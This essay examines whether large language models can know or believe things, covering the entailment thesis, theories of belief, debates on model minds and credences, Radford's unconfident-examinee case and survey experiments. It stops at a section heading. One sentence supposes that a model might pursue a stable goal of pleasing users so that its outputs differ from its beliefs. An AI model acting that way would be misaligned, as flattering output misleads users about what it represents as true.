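# Knowledge-first epistemology and knowledge without belief in AI systems

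## What knowledge and belief are, and why a model's beliefs are disputed

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how people come to have it, and how it differs from opinion and lucky guessing. Its standard examples involve people and, occasionally, dogs. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, present a new kind of case. If a user asks ChatGPT where the Majorelle Garden is and it outputs the correct answer, "Marrakesh", does ChatGPT know where the garden is?

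Many people would casually say yes. Someone who takes the question more seriously may object that knowing something requires believing it, and that a program for predicting words believes nothing, so ChatGPT does not know where the garden is, or anything else. The argument is valid. Most philosophers accept its first premise, but they disagree a great deal about the second.

### Knowledge

The verb "know" has several meanings. A gardener knows how to prune a cactus, which is a skill. A frequent visitor knows Marrakesh, which is a kind of familiarity. Someone may also know that the Majorelle Garden is in Marrakesh. Philosophers call knowing that something is the case propositional knowledge, because what is known is a proposition, which can be true or false. On the usual view, knowing where the garden is also counts as propositional knowledge, since it means knowing, of some place, that the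 garden is there.

Propositional knowledge is factive, meaning that only truths can be known. Nobody knows that the garden is in Casablanca, however good their reasons for thinking so, because it is not there. Beliefs can be false, so a traveller with a misprinted guidebook can still believe that it is. People sometimes say they "knew" that a losing candidate would win, but most philosophers treat this as exaggeration. So a chatbot that outputs a false address does not know that the address is correct, but whether it believes so is still an open question.

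The best-known attempt to define propositional knowledge is the justified-true-belief schema. It holds that a subject S knows a proposition p if and only if:

1. the proposition is true;
2. S believes it;
3. S has a justification for this belief.

The justification condition is meant to rule out lucky guesses. In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that a belief can meet all three conditions and still be true by accident. For example, someone might read the correct time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Philosophers have since proposed many extra conditions, but none has won general agreement.

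Gettier's objection shows at most that the three conditions are not sufficient for knowledge. It does not challenge the belief condition, which is also a thesis in its own right. This entailment thesis holds that, necessarily, whoever knows that p believes that p. People sometimes say things that seem to contradict it, such as "I don't believe it, I know it", but the usual reading of such remarks is "I don't *merely* believe it". Because the thesis covers every possible case, a single possible case of knowledge without belief would refute it, even if every actual knower were also a believer.

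Someone convinced that ChatGPT knows where the garden is can use the thesis to infer that ChatGPT has at least one belief, while someone convinced that ChatGPT has no beliefs can use it to infer that ChatGPT knows nothing. Both kinds of argument appear in the literature on language models, and the thesis gives no reason to prefer one starting premise over the other.

### Belief

In philosophy, to believe that the garden is in Marrakesh is just to take it to be so, with no suggestion of faith or fervour. Belief is a propositional attitude, which is a stance towards a proposition, as are desire and hope. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes dispositional from occurrent attitudes, a distinction that matters for machines. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, meaning that it is inactive but ready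 for use. A judgement that someone is actively making is occurrent.

Belief also comes in degrees, or is closely related to something that does. A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. For example, a visitor might have credence 0.9 that the garden is open today. To believe a proposition outright is to take it to be true without any such qualification. Philosophers disagree about how credence and outright belief are related, but evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

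Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a believer has an internal state that represents the proposition and plays the right causal part in the believer's behaviour. A record of the garden's location that never affected anything would not count as a belief. Dispositionalists such as Ruth Barcan Marcus do not require an internal representation. For them, believing that the garden is in Marrakesh is being disposed to behave as if it were, for example to buy a ticket to Marrakesh rather than Casablanca, to give that answer when asked, and to be surprised on finding an office block at the address.

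According to interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson defended, a system has whatever beliefs and desires the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. The interpretation assigns beliefs and desires together, so a system with no goals would have no beliefs, whatever information it contained.

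The three accounts seldom disagree about people. The traveller has something about Marrakesh in memory, acts on it, and is easiest to understand as believing it. The accounts could disagree about machines, although some philosophers think they mostly do not. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies a range of theories to language agents, programs that combine a language model with components such as memory and planning, and concludes that many of the theories entail that such systems can have beliefs and desires. The clearest exception is psychofunctionalism, which takes the role that defines belief from the scientific study of the human mind. A machine with a very different internal structure may not fill that role.

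### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The Majorelle Garden is in", a good model gives "Marrakesh" a high probability and "banana" a tiny one.

Most current models compute these probabilities with a kind of neural network called a transformer. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, an embedding, and passes the embeddings through many layers. At each layer a mechanism called attention updates every embedding with information from other tokens in the sequence, so that the numbers for "Garden" come to reflect the "Majorelle" before it. The last layer gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

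pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

Here xₖ is the score of token k, and T is a setting called temperature. The lower the temperature, the more probability goes to the top-scoring tokens. To produce text, the software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the whole computation.

The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers on its connections. In pretraining, engineers feed it a huge amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time to raise the probability of the token that came next. If the model gets the location of the Majorelle Garden right, that is because the training text mentioned the place and the weights changed accordingly, not because someone entered the location in a table. Post-training then turns this text-completer into a chatbot, using sample conversations and human rankings of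 its responses. On Chalmers's distinction, a model's dispositional attitudes, if it has any, would lie in the weights, and its occurrent ones in the activations, the temporary patterns of activity that a particular input produces.

Describing a model as a token predictor does not settle whether it has beliefs. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the inference from "it predicts tokens" to "it believes nothing" the redescription fallacy. The inference ignores post-training, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) adds that some internal states could play the role of beliefs as a by-product of training, even though the training procedure makes no reference to belief or truth. This shows only that such states are possible. Finding out whether models have them requires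 examining what trained models do and what goes on inside them.

### Whether models have beliefs

"Inflationists" ascribe mental states to language models, and "deflationists" resist doing so. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) observes that most writers argue about one mental capacity at a time and do not belong wholly to either camp.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, are an exception. They defend nearly the whole range of mental attributions at once, leaving aside only consciousness. They start from an observation any user can make, that ChatGPT understands and answers a question such as what the capital of France is. They then argue through a series of conditionals. If something reliably answers a range of questions about a subject correctly, it has some knowledge of that subject, and anything that knows things also believes them. So if ChatGPT handles questions about gardens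 well, it has knowledge and beliefs about gardens. Further conditionals lead from answering to action, and from action to intentions and goals.

Cappelen and Dever treat each step of this argument as a reasonable inference that strong contrary evidence could overturn. They do not claim that answering constitutes knowing, or that the link between knowledge and belief holds with metaphysical necessity. Their argument therefore does not require the entailment thesis. It requires only that knowledge be good evidence of belief, so a few strange cases of knowledge without belief would not refute it.

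One way to resist the argument is to deny at the outset that ChatGPT literally understands or answers anything. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, finds it natural to tell a colleague that ChatGPT "knows" you are a computer scientist, but counts this as speaking loosely. Shanahan points out that a simple text-only chatbot cannot go and check whether a particular pot is full of water. Shanahan also considers models that take in images or use tools, for which the contrast is less stark. Cappelen and Dever reply that the talk is literal, and that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without, with a reliability they would put, if pressed for a figure, at well over 99%. But people built up that record among humans and animals, and it may not carry over to a fluent machine. Cappelen and Dever anticipate this worry and answer that our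 methods of detecting minds do not seem to depend on what sort of body a mind has.

Someone could also accept that a model answers questions but deny that it knows the answers. Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who takes this position after asking Claude for the capital of Spain and getting the answer "Madrid". They find this hard to take seriously because teachers set tests on the basis that correct answers show what students know, and treating Claude differently without a reason is special pleading. Adam also seems to leave Claude's run of correct answers unexplained. I doubt this is true of everyone who shares his view, since Claude's training on text that is mostly right about Spain offers some explanation.

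Cappelen and Dever would ask why that explanation should rule out knowledge. Describing which neurons are active when a student answers a question does not show that the student knows nothing.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) start instead from existing theories of belief and desire and check whether models meet their conditions. They argue that nearly every such theory requires some mix of internal representations and dispositions to act, and they think the evidence for representations is quite strong. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to read the state of the board from the model's activations. The probes identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%.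 The model also uses this information. Millière and Buckner report that when researchers altered the activations to "flip" a square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board.

Othello is a small, orderly world, though, and representing something is not enough for believing it. Goldstein and Levinstein are much more hesitant about whether models have dispositions to act. Coding agents now break a large task into parts, write and test code, and revise their plans when something fails, and an interpretationist explains such behaviour with beliefs and goals. But the goals come from the user's prompt, and a typical session starts with no memory of earlier ones. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat, because a small change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour a lot. If ChatGPT placed the garden in Marrakesh under one phrasing and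 in Rabat under another, it would be unclear which of the two it believed.

Goldstein and Levinstein sketch two replies. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs, in which case no single believer called ChatGPT has an opinion about the garden. Or perhaps a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varying outputs, and what the model outputs differs from what it believes. They leave the matter open, but expect representationalists to find it easier to settle than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect a model's internals completely.

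Chalmers suggests that researchers can set much of this dispute aside for now. To predict and explain an AI system, they need to know what it represents as true and what it aims at, and they can study both without deciding whether it has a mind. Chalmers therefore introduces generalized propositional attitudes, which work somewhat like beliefs and desires but do not require a mind. Even a thermostat has them, since it can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70. A language model's attitudes are far richer, though patchy. In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then recommended flying to Rome to see the tower. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it still did not name the Eiffel Tower.

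This approach is sensible for research, but it does not answer the question about the garden. The entailment thesis says that knowers *believe*, and it is not obvious that a thermostat's attitude to the temperature is belief in that sense. Chalmers thinks that there are several notions close to "belief", and that disputes over which is the real one are at least partly verbal. If so, whether ChatGPT meets the belief condition on knowledge may depend on which notion is used.

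Measuring a model's confidence might seem a more modest aim. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who ascribe credences to models generally mean it literally, that the existence of such credences is plausible but unproven, and that the usual ways of measuring them may not track them even if they exist. Their example is the proposition that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*, and they examine three methods:

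- Researchers can ask the model how confident it is. But the software draws the reply by lottery, so a single reply of "75%" is only one of several that could have come out.
- They can put the question many times and count. If "David Fincher" comes back in 95 of 100 trials, they infer a credence of about 0.95. But the count depends on the temperature and the sampling method, which the user chooses. Keeling and Street think that neutral settings could remove this distortion, but that nobody has yet explained why the resulting frequencies should reveal a credence.
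- They can read off the probability that the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether Fincher directed the film. But that is the probability of a token, and a credence is confidence in a proposition.

Keeling and Street try several other formulas for turning the probabilities of tokens into a model's confidence in a proposition. Adding up the probabilities of "Yes", "sure", "absolutely" and other equivalents is an improvement, but some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". Dividing by the total for all the yes-tokens and no-tokens corrects for this, but it also excludes "probably" and "unsure", which do express an attitude to the proposition. Nobody knows how to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one number. Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

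A high probability on "Marrakesh" is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT is *sure* where the garden is, but none of this shows that models lack credences, let alone that they lack outright beliefs. Researchers have also looked for an internal marker of truth, separate from the output, and how to interpret those tests is also disputed.

### Two ways around the dispute

The argument that ChatGPT lacks knowledge had two premises, that knowing requires believing and that models believe nothing. The dispute over models' beliefs bears on the second. Two lines of thought in epistemology start with the first, by asking how knowledge relates to belief.

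One view is that knowledge does not require belief. Its classic example is Colin Radford's unconfident examinee, who gives correct answers learned long ago but thinks they are guesses. If the examinee knows the answers without believing them, the entailment thesis (that knowing something entails believing it) is false, and a model's lack of beliefs would not by itself show that it lacks knowledge.

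The other keeps the thesis that whoever knows something also believes it, but reverses the order of explanation. Knowledge-first epistemology, which Timothy Williamson launched, takes knowledge as basic and explains belief through it. On this approach, we can ask whether ChatGPT knows that the garden is in Marrakesh without first establishing that it believes this.

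## The unconfident examinee and whether knowledge requires belief

Colin Radford argued for knowledge without belief in his 1966 paper "Knowledge – By Examples". Its best-known example is Jean, a French Canadian who sincerely says that he knows nothing about English history. In Ambardekar's retelling in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*, a man named Tom quizzes him anyway. Jean hesitates, needs prompting, and is fairly certain that his answers are wrong, but he gets five of the ten questions right, including the year Elizabeth I died, 1603. When told that 1603 was correct, Jean supposes he might have "picked that up on a Shakespeare course or somewhere".

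Philosophers had noticed people like Jean before Radford. In 1952 A. D. Woozley argued against the idea that knowledge requires certainty, remarking that if it did, examiners at oral examinations would have credited many candidates with knowledge they did not have. Someone can be unsure of something and still believe it, like a person who believes the door is locked but goes back to check. Radford makes a stronger claim, that Jean lacks even belief.

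The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Jean once learned that Elizabeth died in 1603 and has retained it, so he knows it.
2. Jean does not take it to be true that Elizabeth died in 1603, so he does not believe it.
3. Therefore someone can know a thing without believing it, and the entailment thesis is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Radford did not defend either premise at length. Ambardekar suggests that Radford thought Jean's behaviour made the lack of belief obvious. Critics have attacked both premises, and some have objected to relying so heavily on the example.

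### Whether the example is clear enough to use

Keith Lehrer replied to Radford in 1968, and David Armstrong did in 1969. Both denied that Jean's case is a clear example of knowledge without belief. Armstrong thought philosophers should first build a theory of knowledge and belief on firmer evidence, then see what the theory implies about Jean.

Radford answered in 1988 that "perhaps it is a clear case". He suggested that so many philosophers disagreed with him because they had learned, and later taught, the definition of knowledge as justified true belief without having cases like Jean's in mind. "A restricted diet of examples has fed their essentialism," he wrote. This is a reasonable guess, but it does not show that they are wrong about Jean, because they may have drawn the right lesson even if they considered only ordinary cases.

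If Radford's guess is right, people with no training in philosophy should be more willing to say that Jean knows without believing. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tested this with a similar story. Most of the people they asked said that the examinee knew the date, while only a minority said that she believed it.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also object to the order in which Armstrong proceeds, because they think even an unclear case can be evidence. Suppose two theories agree about every clear case of knowledge and belief, but only one predicts situations in which it is clear that a person knows something and unclear whether the person believes it. If Jean's case is one of these, it supports that theory, and nobody needs to decide beforehand whether he believes the date.

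That seems right, and it makes Jean's case hard to dismiss. It also weakens a common defense of the entailment thesis, which is to treat it as obvious until someone produces a convincing counterexample. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel think that defenders of the thesis should give a positive argument for it.

### Whether Jean knows the date

Radford supported the first premise by saying, "He remembers, so he knows." He meant that Jean gives the right answer because he once learned it and has retained it, so he isn't right by luck.

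The number of right answers supports this. If someone guessing blindly had a one in twenty chance on each question, they would get five or more out of ten right about once in 16,000 quizzes. The real odds depend on the questions and on how much Tom's prompts gave away, but luck is a poor explanation of Jean's score, and Jean has almost certainly retained some English history.

But Jean also got five questions wrong, and nothing in the story suggests that his right answers felt any different to him from his wrong ones. From his point of view, 1603 was a guess. He would be a poor person to ask for the date, because he could not say which of his answers to trust.

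One could object that Jean is not confident enough to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) lists this among the possible replies to Radford. But if the only reason for requiring confidence is that knowledge requires belief, the reply assumes what Radford denies.

Lehrer argued that if Jean does not believe that Elizabeth died in 1603, he does not know it. Without that belief, Jean does not believe that he knows the date either. Lehrer inferred that Jean does not know that his answer is correct, even when it is. And if Jean knows what he has answered but does not know that the answer is correct, then he does not know the date. The weak step is from Jean's not believing that he knows to his not knowing that he is right. Someone who thinks Jean can know the date without believing it will probably think he can also know his answer is correct without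 believing that.

Ambardekar, who ultimately agrees with Radford, presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If Jean has a good reason for his doubts, that reason counts against his evidence and prevents him from knowing. If he has no good reason, he is being irrational, and the irrationality may be a sign of a deeper fault in his thinking, which would make it implausible to credit him with knowledge.

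The first half of the dilemma is a serious problem for Jean. As far as he can tell, he has never studied the subject, which is a good reason to distrust a date that comes to mind. The second half is less convincing. A well-prepared student who briefly loses her nerve has no good reason for her doubts, but that is hardly a deep fault in her thinking. So the best example for Radford may be a nervous student who has studied, and later writers have mostly used that kind of example.

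The quiz setting may also make people more willing to say that someone knows the answer. A teacher asked how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria might just count the right answers, without asking about the students' reasons. Some philosophers conclude that "know" has a second, lightweight sense that requires no justification. In that sense, Jean's poor grounds for his answer would not matter. But on the usual account, lightweight knowledge is still true *belief*, so it does not give Radford a counterexample.

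Armstrong wanted a theory of knowledge before deciding whether Jean knows, and David Lewis's theory allows that Jean does. Lewis held that a person knows something if their evidence rules out every relevant possibility in which it is false. The blog post *Knowledge, belief, and Anton's Syndrome* applies this to a timid student who knows an answer but thinks she is guessing. Because she lacks confidence, she gives some real probability to being wrong, and on Lewis's account that makes the possibilities in which she is wrong relevant. She can still know the answer if her evidence rules them out, which it does if she would have had different evidence had the answer been wrong.

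This can happen only if the student also gives some probability to having evidence that she does not have. People are normally confident about what their evidence is, so Lewis's account predicts that knowledge without belief is possible but rare. Jean may be such a case, since he cannot tell whether the date in his head is a memory.

The same post describes a case in which Lewis's account attributes knowledge too readily. People with Anton's syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Suppose that one such person has no visual experience at all but is completely convinced that they can see. Their evidence rules out every possibility in which they can see, so on Lewis's account they know that they are blind. That seems wrong, which suggests that knowledge and belief are more closely connected than Lewis allowed.

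### Whether Jean believes it after all

Other critics accept that Jean knows the date and reject the second premise. People often say they do not believe something when they plainly do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Walter, who comes home to find that his house has burned down and says "I don't believe it". If he really did not believe it, it would be strange for him to phone his insurance company. Unlike Walter, Jean means what he says about his ignorance, so if he has a belief about Elizabeth's death, he does not know that he has it.

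Armstrong thought that this was possible. In 1973 he imagined that Jean had been taught the wrong date, had forgotten the lesson, and later "guessed" that date. It would be natural to say that Jean had held a false belief without realising it, and that this belief produced his answer. If so, we should say the same when the date he was taught is correct. This is a good argument against anyone who readily accepts that Jean unconsciously believed the wrong date. But Radford could reply that in both cases Jean retained a piece of information without ever coming to believe it again.

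Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, develop the reply in more detail. Their examinee is Kate, who has memorised the date of Elizabeth's death and is relieved to find it in the last question of a history test. Before she can recall it, the teacher announces that one minute is left. Kate panics, her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603", feeling that she can only guess.

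Rose and Schaffer agree that Kate has no occurrent belief about the date, because she does not consciously endorse it. But they point out that knowledge cannot require occurrent belief. Most adults have known since childhood that 7 + 5 = 12, even while asleep, though they only occasionally think it consciously. The entailment thesis must therefore concern dispositional belief, which Rose and Schaffer describe as information available to the mind for endorsement. Kate's blank mind and feeling of guessing show only that she is not endorsing the date at that moment.

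They give three reasons for thinking that Kate believes it dispositionally. First, the date is still in her memory, since a moment of panic has presumably not erased it. Second, it seems to guide her hand, because otherwise her writing "1603" would be a remarkable coincidence. Third, they argue that she can be disposed to endorse the date even though she did not endorse it when asked. Her panic *masks* her belief, just as careful packing masks a fragile glass's disposition to break when the glass survives a blow.

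This is a strong reply, partly because it uses Radford's own evidence. He says that the examinee knows the date because she has retained it and answers from it. If that is also enough for belief, then any evidence that she knows is also evidence that she believes. It might be enough for a language model too, if its training has stored a fact that its answers draw on.

The reply works better for Kate than for Jean. Kate expected to remember the date, and will probably recall it once she calms down. Jean is not panicking, and might still have called 1603 a guess if Tom had given him the whole afternoon. His settled opinion that he knows no English history stops him from endorsing the date, and that opinion is part of his mind, whereas packaging is outside the glass. If a person's settled opinions can count as masks, it is hard to tell a masked belief from an absent one. Rose and Schaffer's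 other two reasons still apply to Jean, but they depend on the claim that a stored memory that guides an answer is a belief.

### Different amounts of conviction

So far both sides have treated belief as something an examinee either has or lacks. Baumann (2019), in *Knowledge Requires Belief*, argues that the dispute looks different once we consider how strongly a person is convinced.

Baumann distinguishes the conviction needed for "belief as such", the ordinary kind we have in mind when we ask what someone believes, from the conviction needed for knowledge, which Baumann calls "belief for knowledge". These are two thresholds on the same scale rather than two kinds of mental state, and either can be the higher one. Baumann compares apples, which may be good enough for a cake without being good enough to eat raw, especially if the other ingredients are excellent. Similarly, very good evidence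 can make up for weak conviction, so a person can know something without being convinced enough to count as believing it in the ordinary sense.

Baumann's example is a nervous pupil who gives a correct answer about the structure of DNA without much confidence. To use invented numbers, if ordinary belief requires a conviction of 0.75 but the pupil's excellent preparation lowers the threshold for knowledge to 0.55, then the pupil, whose conviction is 0.6, knows the answer without believing it in the ordinary sense.

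A person can also have a true belief based on good evidence without having knowledge. In an example that Baumann adapts from David James Anderson, a gambler named Jones has bet heavily on a horse called Papa Clem. The horse loses, and Jones gets good evidence of this. He reluctantly believes it, but any hopeful sign would change his mind, and minutes later he sees a friend who also backed the horse but does not look disappointed. Baumann thinks that before Jones sees the friend, he believes that the horse has lost but does not know it, because his conviction is too unstable.

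On this view, the entailment thesis is true of belief for knowledge but false of belief as such. It implies that knowledge always requires some minimum of conviction, so it is not just the empty claim that knowledge requires whatever knowledge requires. But Baumann assumes this minimum without arguing for it, so the view cannot show that Radford was wrong to think that knowledge needs no belief of any kind.

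If "Mary knows that it's raining but she doesn't believe it" can be true, Baumann also has to explain why it sounds so bad. Baumann replies that we seldom have reason to say both things at once. People do sometimes say both, though. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel quote a 1918 play by Eugene O'Neill in which a son says of his father, whose ship was lost three years earlier, "he knows – but he won't believe".

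Baumann's proposal does not count Jean as knowing the date. Baumann assumes that neither threshold can fall below 0.5, since otherwise a person could believe something while thinking it more likely to be false. Jean is fairly certain that his answers are wrong, so his conviction about 1603 is well below 0.5. The proposal also excludes anyone who picks one year from several that seem about equally likely. Baumann's hesitant pupil must still think the answer more likely right than wrong.

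### A cautious believer

Ambardekar also abandons the example of Jean, but thinks a different one can save Radford's conclusion. In it, Saraswati is sitting a history examination and also has to say when Elizabeth died. Her textbooks did not give the year. According to one, the queen died in the early 1600s, in the year the "Father of New France" sailed to Canada. According to another, Samuel de Champlain sailed there a year before the Treaty of London, which dates from 1604. She also remembers that the statue of Champlain in Quebec is engraved with the word "Père", French for "father".

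Saraswati sees that if Champlain was the Father of New France, Elizabeth died in 1603. But she cares more about avoiding false beliefs than about gaining true ones, and she suspends judgment about whether he was. With a minute left she writes "1603", because she thinks that date is more likely than not to be right. After the examination she hurries to the library, finds the date confirmed in twelve books, and only then accepts it.

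Ambardekar holds that Saraswati's evidence was just sufficient for knowledge, so she knew the date before she believed it. The example avoids Rose and Schaffer's reply because Saraswati worked out her answer consciously, so no hidden belief is needed to explain it. It also avoids the dilemma about irrationality, because suspending judgment when the evidence is only just good enough is careful and arguably a virtue.

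A critic could still say that choosing "1603" shows a disposition to treat the date as true. Ambardekar answers that one forced choice is not enough for belief. Saraswati does not assent to the date, and she might also refuse to bet on it or repeat it to her friends. She is somewhere between believing and not believing. That is enough for Ambardekar's purpose, because the entailment thesis says that knowers fully believe what they know.

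The claim that Saraswati knows is doubtful, because one word on a statue is thin evidence that Champlain was the Father of New France. Ambardekar lists facts that would have made the case more comfortable, such as that Champlain was French, and the list shows how little Saraswati had to go on. Radford could at least say that Jean remembered the date, whereas Saraswati inferred her answer from a premise she did not accept. She also ran to the library to find out. Someone who thinks her evidence was good enough will call this double-checking, but it is just as natural to say that she did not know yet.

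### The need for an account of belief

Radford and his critics can agree on nearly everything about Jean's state of mind. The date was in his memory and produced his answer, he did not assent to it, and he would probably have turned down a bet on it. They disagree about whether someone in that state believes that Elizabeth died in 1603, and more detail about Jean will not settle the disagreement.

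Whether Jean believes the date depends on what belief is. On a representationalist account, he probably does. On a dispositionalist account, he has only a few of the dispositions that make up the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the outright belief that the traditional definition of knowledge requires as something close to having settled the question, which Jean has not done. It also reports Maria Rosa Antognazza's more radical view that nobody can believe what they directly apprehend. On her account, knowing something *excludes* believing it, so Jean's lack of confidence is irrelevant.

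Defending the entailment thesis against Radford therefore requires an account of belief on which Jean believes his answer, and reasons for accepting that account that do not rely on the thesis. Counting Jean's memory as a belief because he knows the date and knowers must believe would be circular. Rose and Schaffer avoid the circle in part, since their point about sleepers and arithmetic is a good independent reason to think that beliefs can be inactive. But a sleeper who wakes up will readily agree that 7 + 5 = 12, so Rose and Schaffer still need a reason to think that a person can believe an answer he would call a guess however long he thought about it.

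## Experiments on whether people attribute knowledge without belief

Radford and his early critics agreed that their dispute depended partly on what English speakers would say about the examinee, but for four decades they relied on their own sense of the language. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel instead surveyed passers-by at the University of Wisconsin. They offered them a candy bar for reading a short story and answering one yes-or-no question, either whether the main character knew something or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version of each question.

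One story was about Kate, the student who panics in her history exam and writes "1603" as a guess. The other four had different characters:

- Jamie has just watched a horror film in which aliens hatch in taps. When a friend turns on the kitchen tap, Jamie shouts at her to stop.
- Juliet, a professor, has good evidence that student athletes are as capable as other students, and she sincerely says so. She still treats them as less intelligent.
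- Ben has read that a bridge on his way to work is closed. The next morning he is enjoying his music and drives towards it anyway.
- Tim has overwhelming evidence that his wife is having an affair. He angrily denies it, but he gets anxious whenever she comes home late.

| Story | Said the character knows | Said the character believes |
|---|---|---|
| Kate | 87% | 37% |
| Jamie | 83% | 30% |
| Juliet | 63% | 23% |
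| Ben | 67% | 50% |
| Tim | 87% | 67% |
| All five | 77% | 41% |

The gaps for Kate, Jamie and Juliet were statistically significant. Those for Ben and Tim were not, though they went in the same direction.

Nobody answered both questions, so we can't count the people who would attribute knowledge and deny belief. But we can work out a minimum if we assume that the two groups of respondents were alike. If 87% of people would say that Kate knows and only 37% would say that she believes, then at least 50% would say the first and not the second. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel estimated that perhaps half of their respondents had intuitions that conflict with the entailment thesis.

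### Other explanations of the gap

To check whether people were answering carelessly or using "know" and "believe" in some odd way, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel included two easy cases. In one, a man watches a tree fall in his yard, and 90% of people said he knew it had fallen. In the other, a woman is about to receive a late charge because her payment got lost in the post, and nobody said she believed the charge was coming.

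People may also avoid "believes" because it sounds too weak for someone who knows, just as it would be misleading to say that some of the guests have left when all of them have. If so, they should be readier to say that Kate believes her answer when it is wrong, because she then doesn't know it. But when Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel changed her answer to 1613, which is wrong, only 27% said that she believed it, which is good evidence against this explanation.

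The verb "believe" could still have skewed the answers. "I believe that" often signals either a faith-like conviction or uncertainty, and *Belief*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes the same double use in Urdu and Swahili. So Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also asked what the characters *thought*. For Ben, Juliet and Jamie this made little difference. 39% said yes, compared with 34% for "believe". But 77% said that Kate thought Elizabeth died in 1603, about twice as many as said that she believed it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suspect that some people took "think" to mean "guess". When Mark Phelan repeated the experiments about Kate, he got similar results, except that the figure for "think" was 50%. Kate, the examinee, is the best-known example of knowledge without belief, so it matters that her result depends so much on the verb.

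Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel asked forty people directly whether someone can know that something is true without believing it, and twenty-one said yes. The researchers put little weight on this result because people without philosophical training sometimes also deny that knowledge requires truth.

Their explanation comes from Gilbert Ryle, who wrote in 1949 that "know" is a verb of capacity and "believe" a verb of tendency. Someone can be capable of juggling six balls even if most attempts fail. Similarly, Juliet can use what she has learned about student athletes, but doesn't do so consistently. If knowledge requires only the capacity, she knows that the athletes are just as capable, but if belief also requires the tendency, it is unclear whether she believes it.

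### Asking about stored information

Rose and Schaffer think that Kate does believe the date, but they first strengthened the evidence against their view. They asked the same people whether Kate knew the date and whether she believed it. Just over half said that she knew it and did not believe it, and the order of the questions made no difference. In case people were answering from Kate's point of view, as someone might say that medieval scholars "knew" the earth was flat, they asked another group whether Kate *actually* knew and *actually* believed the date. Half still attributed knowledge without belief.

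They explained the result by saying that the story dwells on how Kate feels, which leads readers to think of occurrent, or conscious, belief. In a simplified calculation, they assumed that half of the readers take "believe" in the occurrent sense and all answer no, while the other half take it in the dispositional sense and answer yes whenever they would say that Kate knows. The figure for belief should then be about 44%, half the figure for knowledge. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel found 37%.

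Rose and Schaffer then tried three ways of getting people to think about dispositional belief:

- They asked whether Kate still believed the date, and explained that by this they meant having it stored in her mind, whether or not she could recall it. Now 61% attributed both knowledge and belief.
- They left the question about Kate alone but added Dave, who had studied with her and was sleeping through the exam. They first asked whether Dave believed that Elizabeth died in 1603, and 83% said yes. Then 47% attributed both knowledge and belief to Kate, which was the most common answer.
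- They asked whether Kate was "disposed to believe" the date, and 55% attributed both.

Jamie's story gave similar results with the added explanation and with a sleeping friend.

The wording about information held in the mind is the weakest of these tests. It is almost the same as asking whether Kate has the date in memory. The story makes it fairly plain that she does, so people could say yes whatever they thought about belief. Joshua Knobe raised a similar worry with Rose and Schaffer, that people might be accepting a made-up meaning for the sake of the question. "Disposed to believe" has a different problem, since a juror who has not heard the evidence may be disposed to believe that the defendant is guilty without believing it yet.

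The version with Dave is better because the question about Kate is the same as before. It gives fairly good evidence that people have a sense of "believe" that applies to sleepers, and that they will use it for Kate if reminded of it. However, people who have just said that Dave believes the date may feel they should say the same about Kate, since she studied it too. In each of the revised experiments, about one person in five still attributed knowledge without belief. Rose and Schaffer suspect this is mostly noise.

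Rose and Schaffer rewrote Juliet's story because the original Juliet is prejudiced, and earlier experiments had found that people attribute knowledge more readily to someone whose behaviour they disapprove of. In the new story, an absent-minded Juliet thinks it is Saturday, but it is Wednesday, and she teaches her class and holds her office hours as she does every Wednesday. Participants' answers were now scattered, and the largest group, 37%, denied both knowledge and belief.

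But the new story changes more than the morality. The prejudiced Juliet affirms the truth and acts against it, while the absent-minded Juliet thinks something false and acts on the truth. This difference could easily affect whether people say she knows, so the experiment does not show that disapproval produced the original result.

### Dogs, God and a student who rejects her physics course

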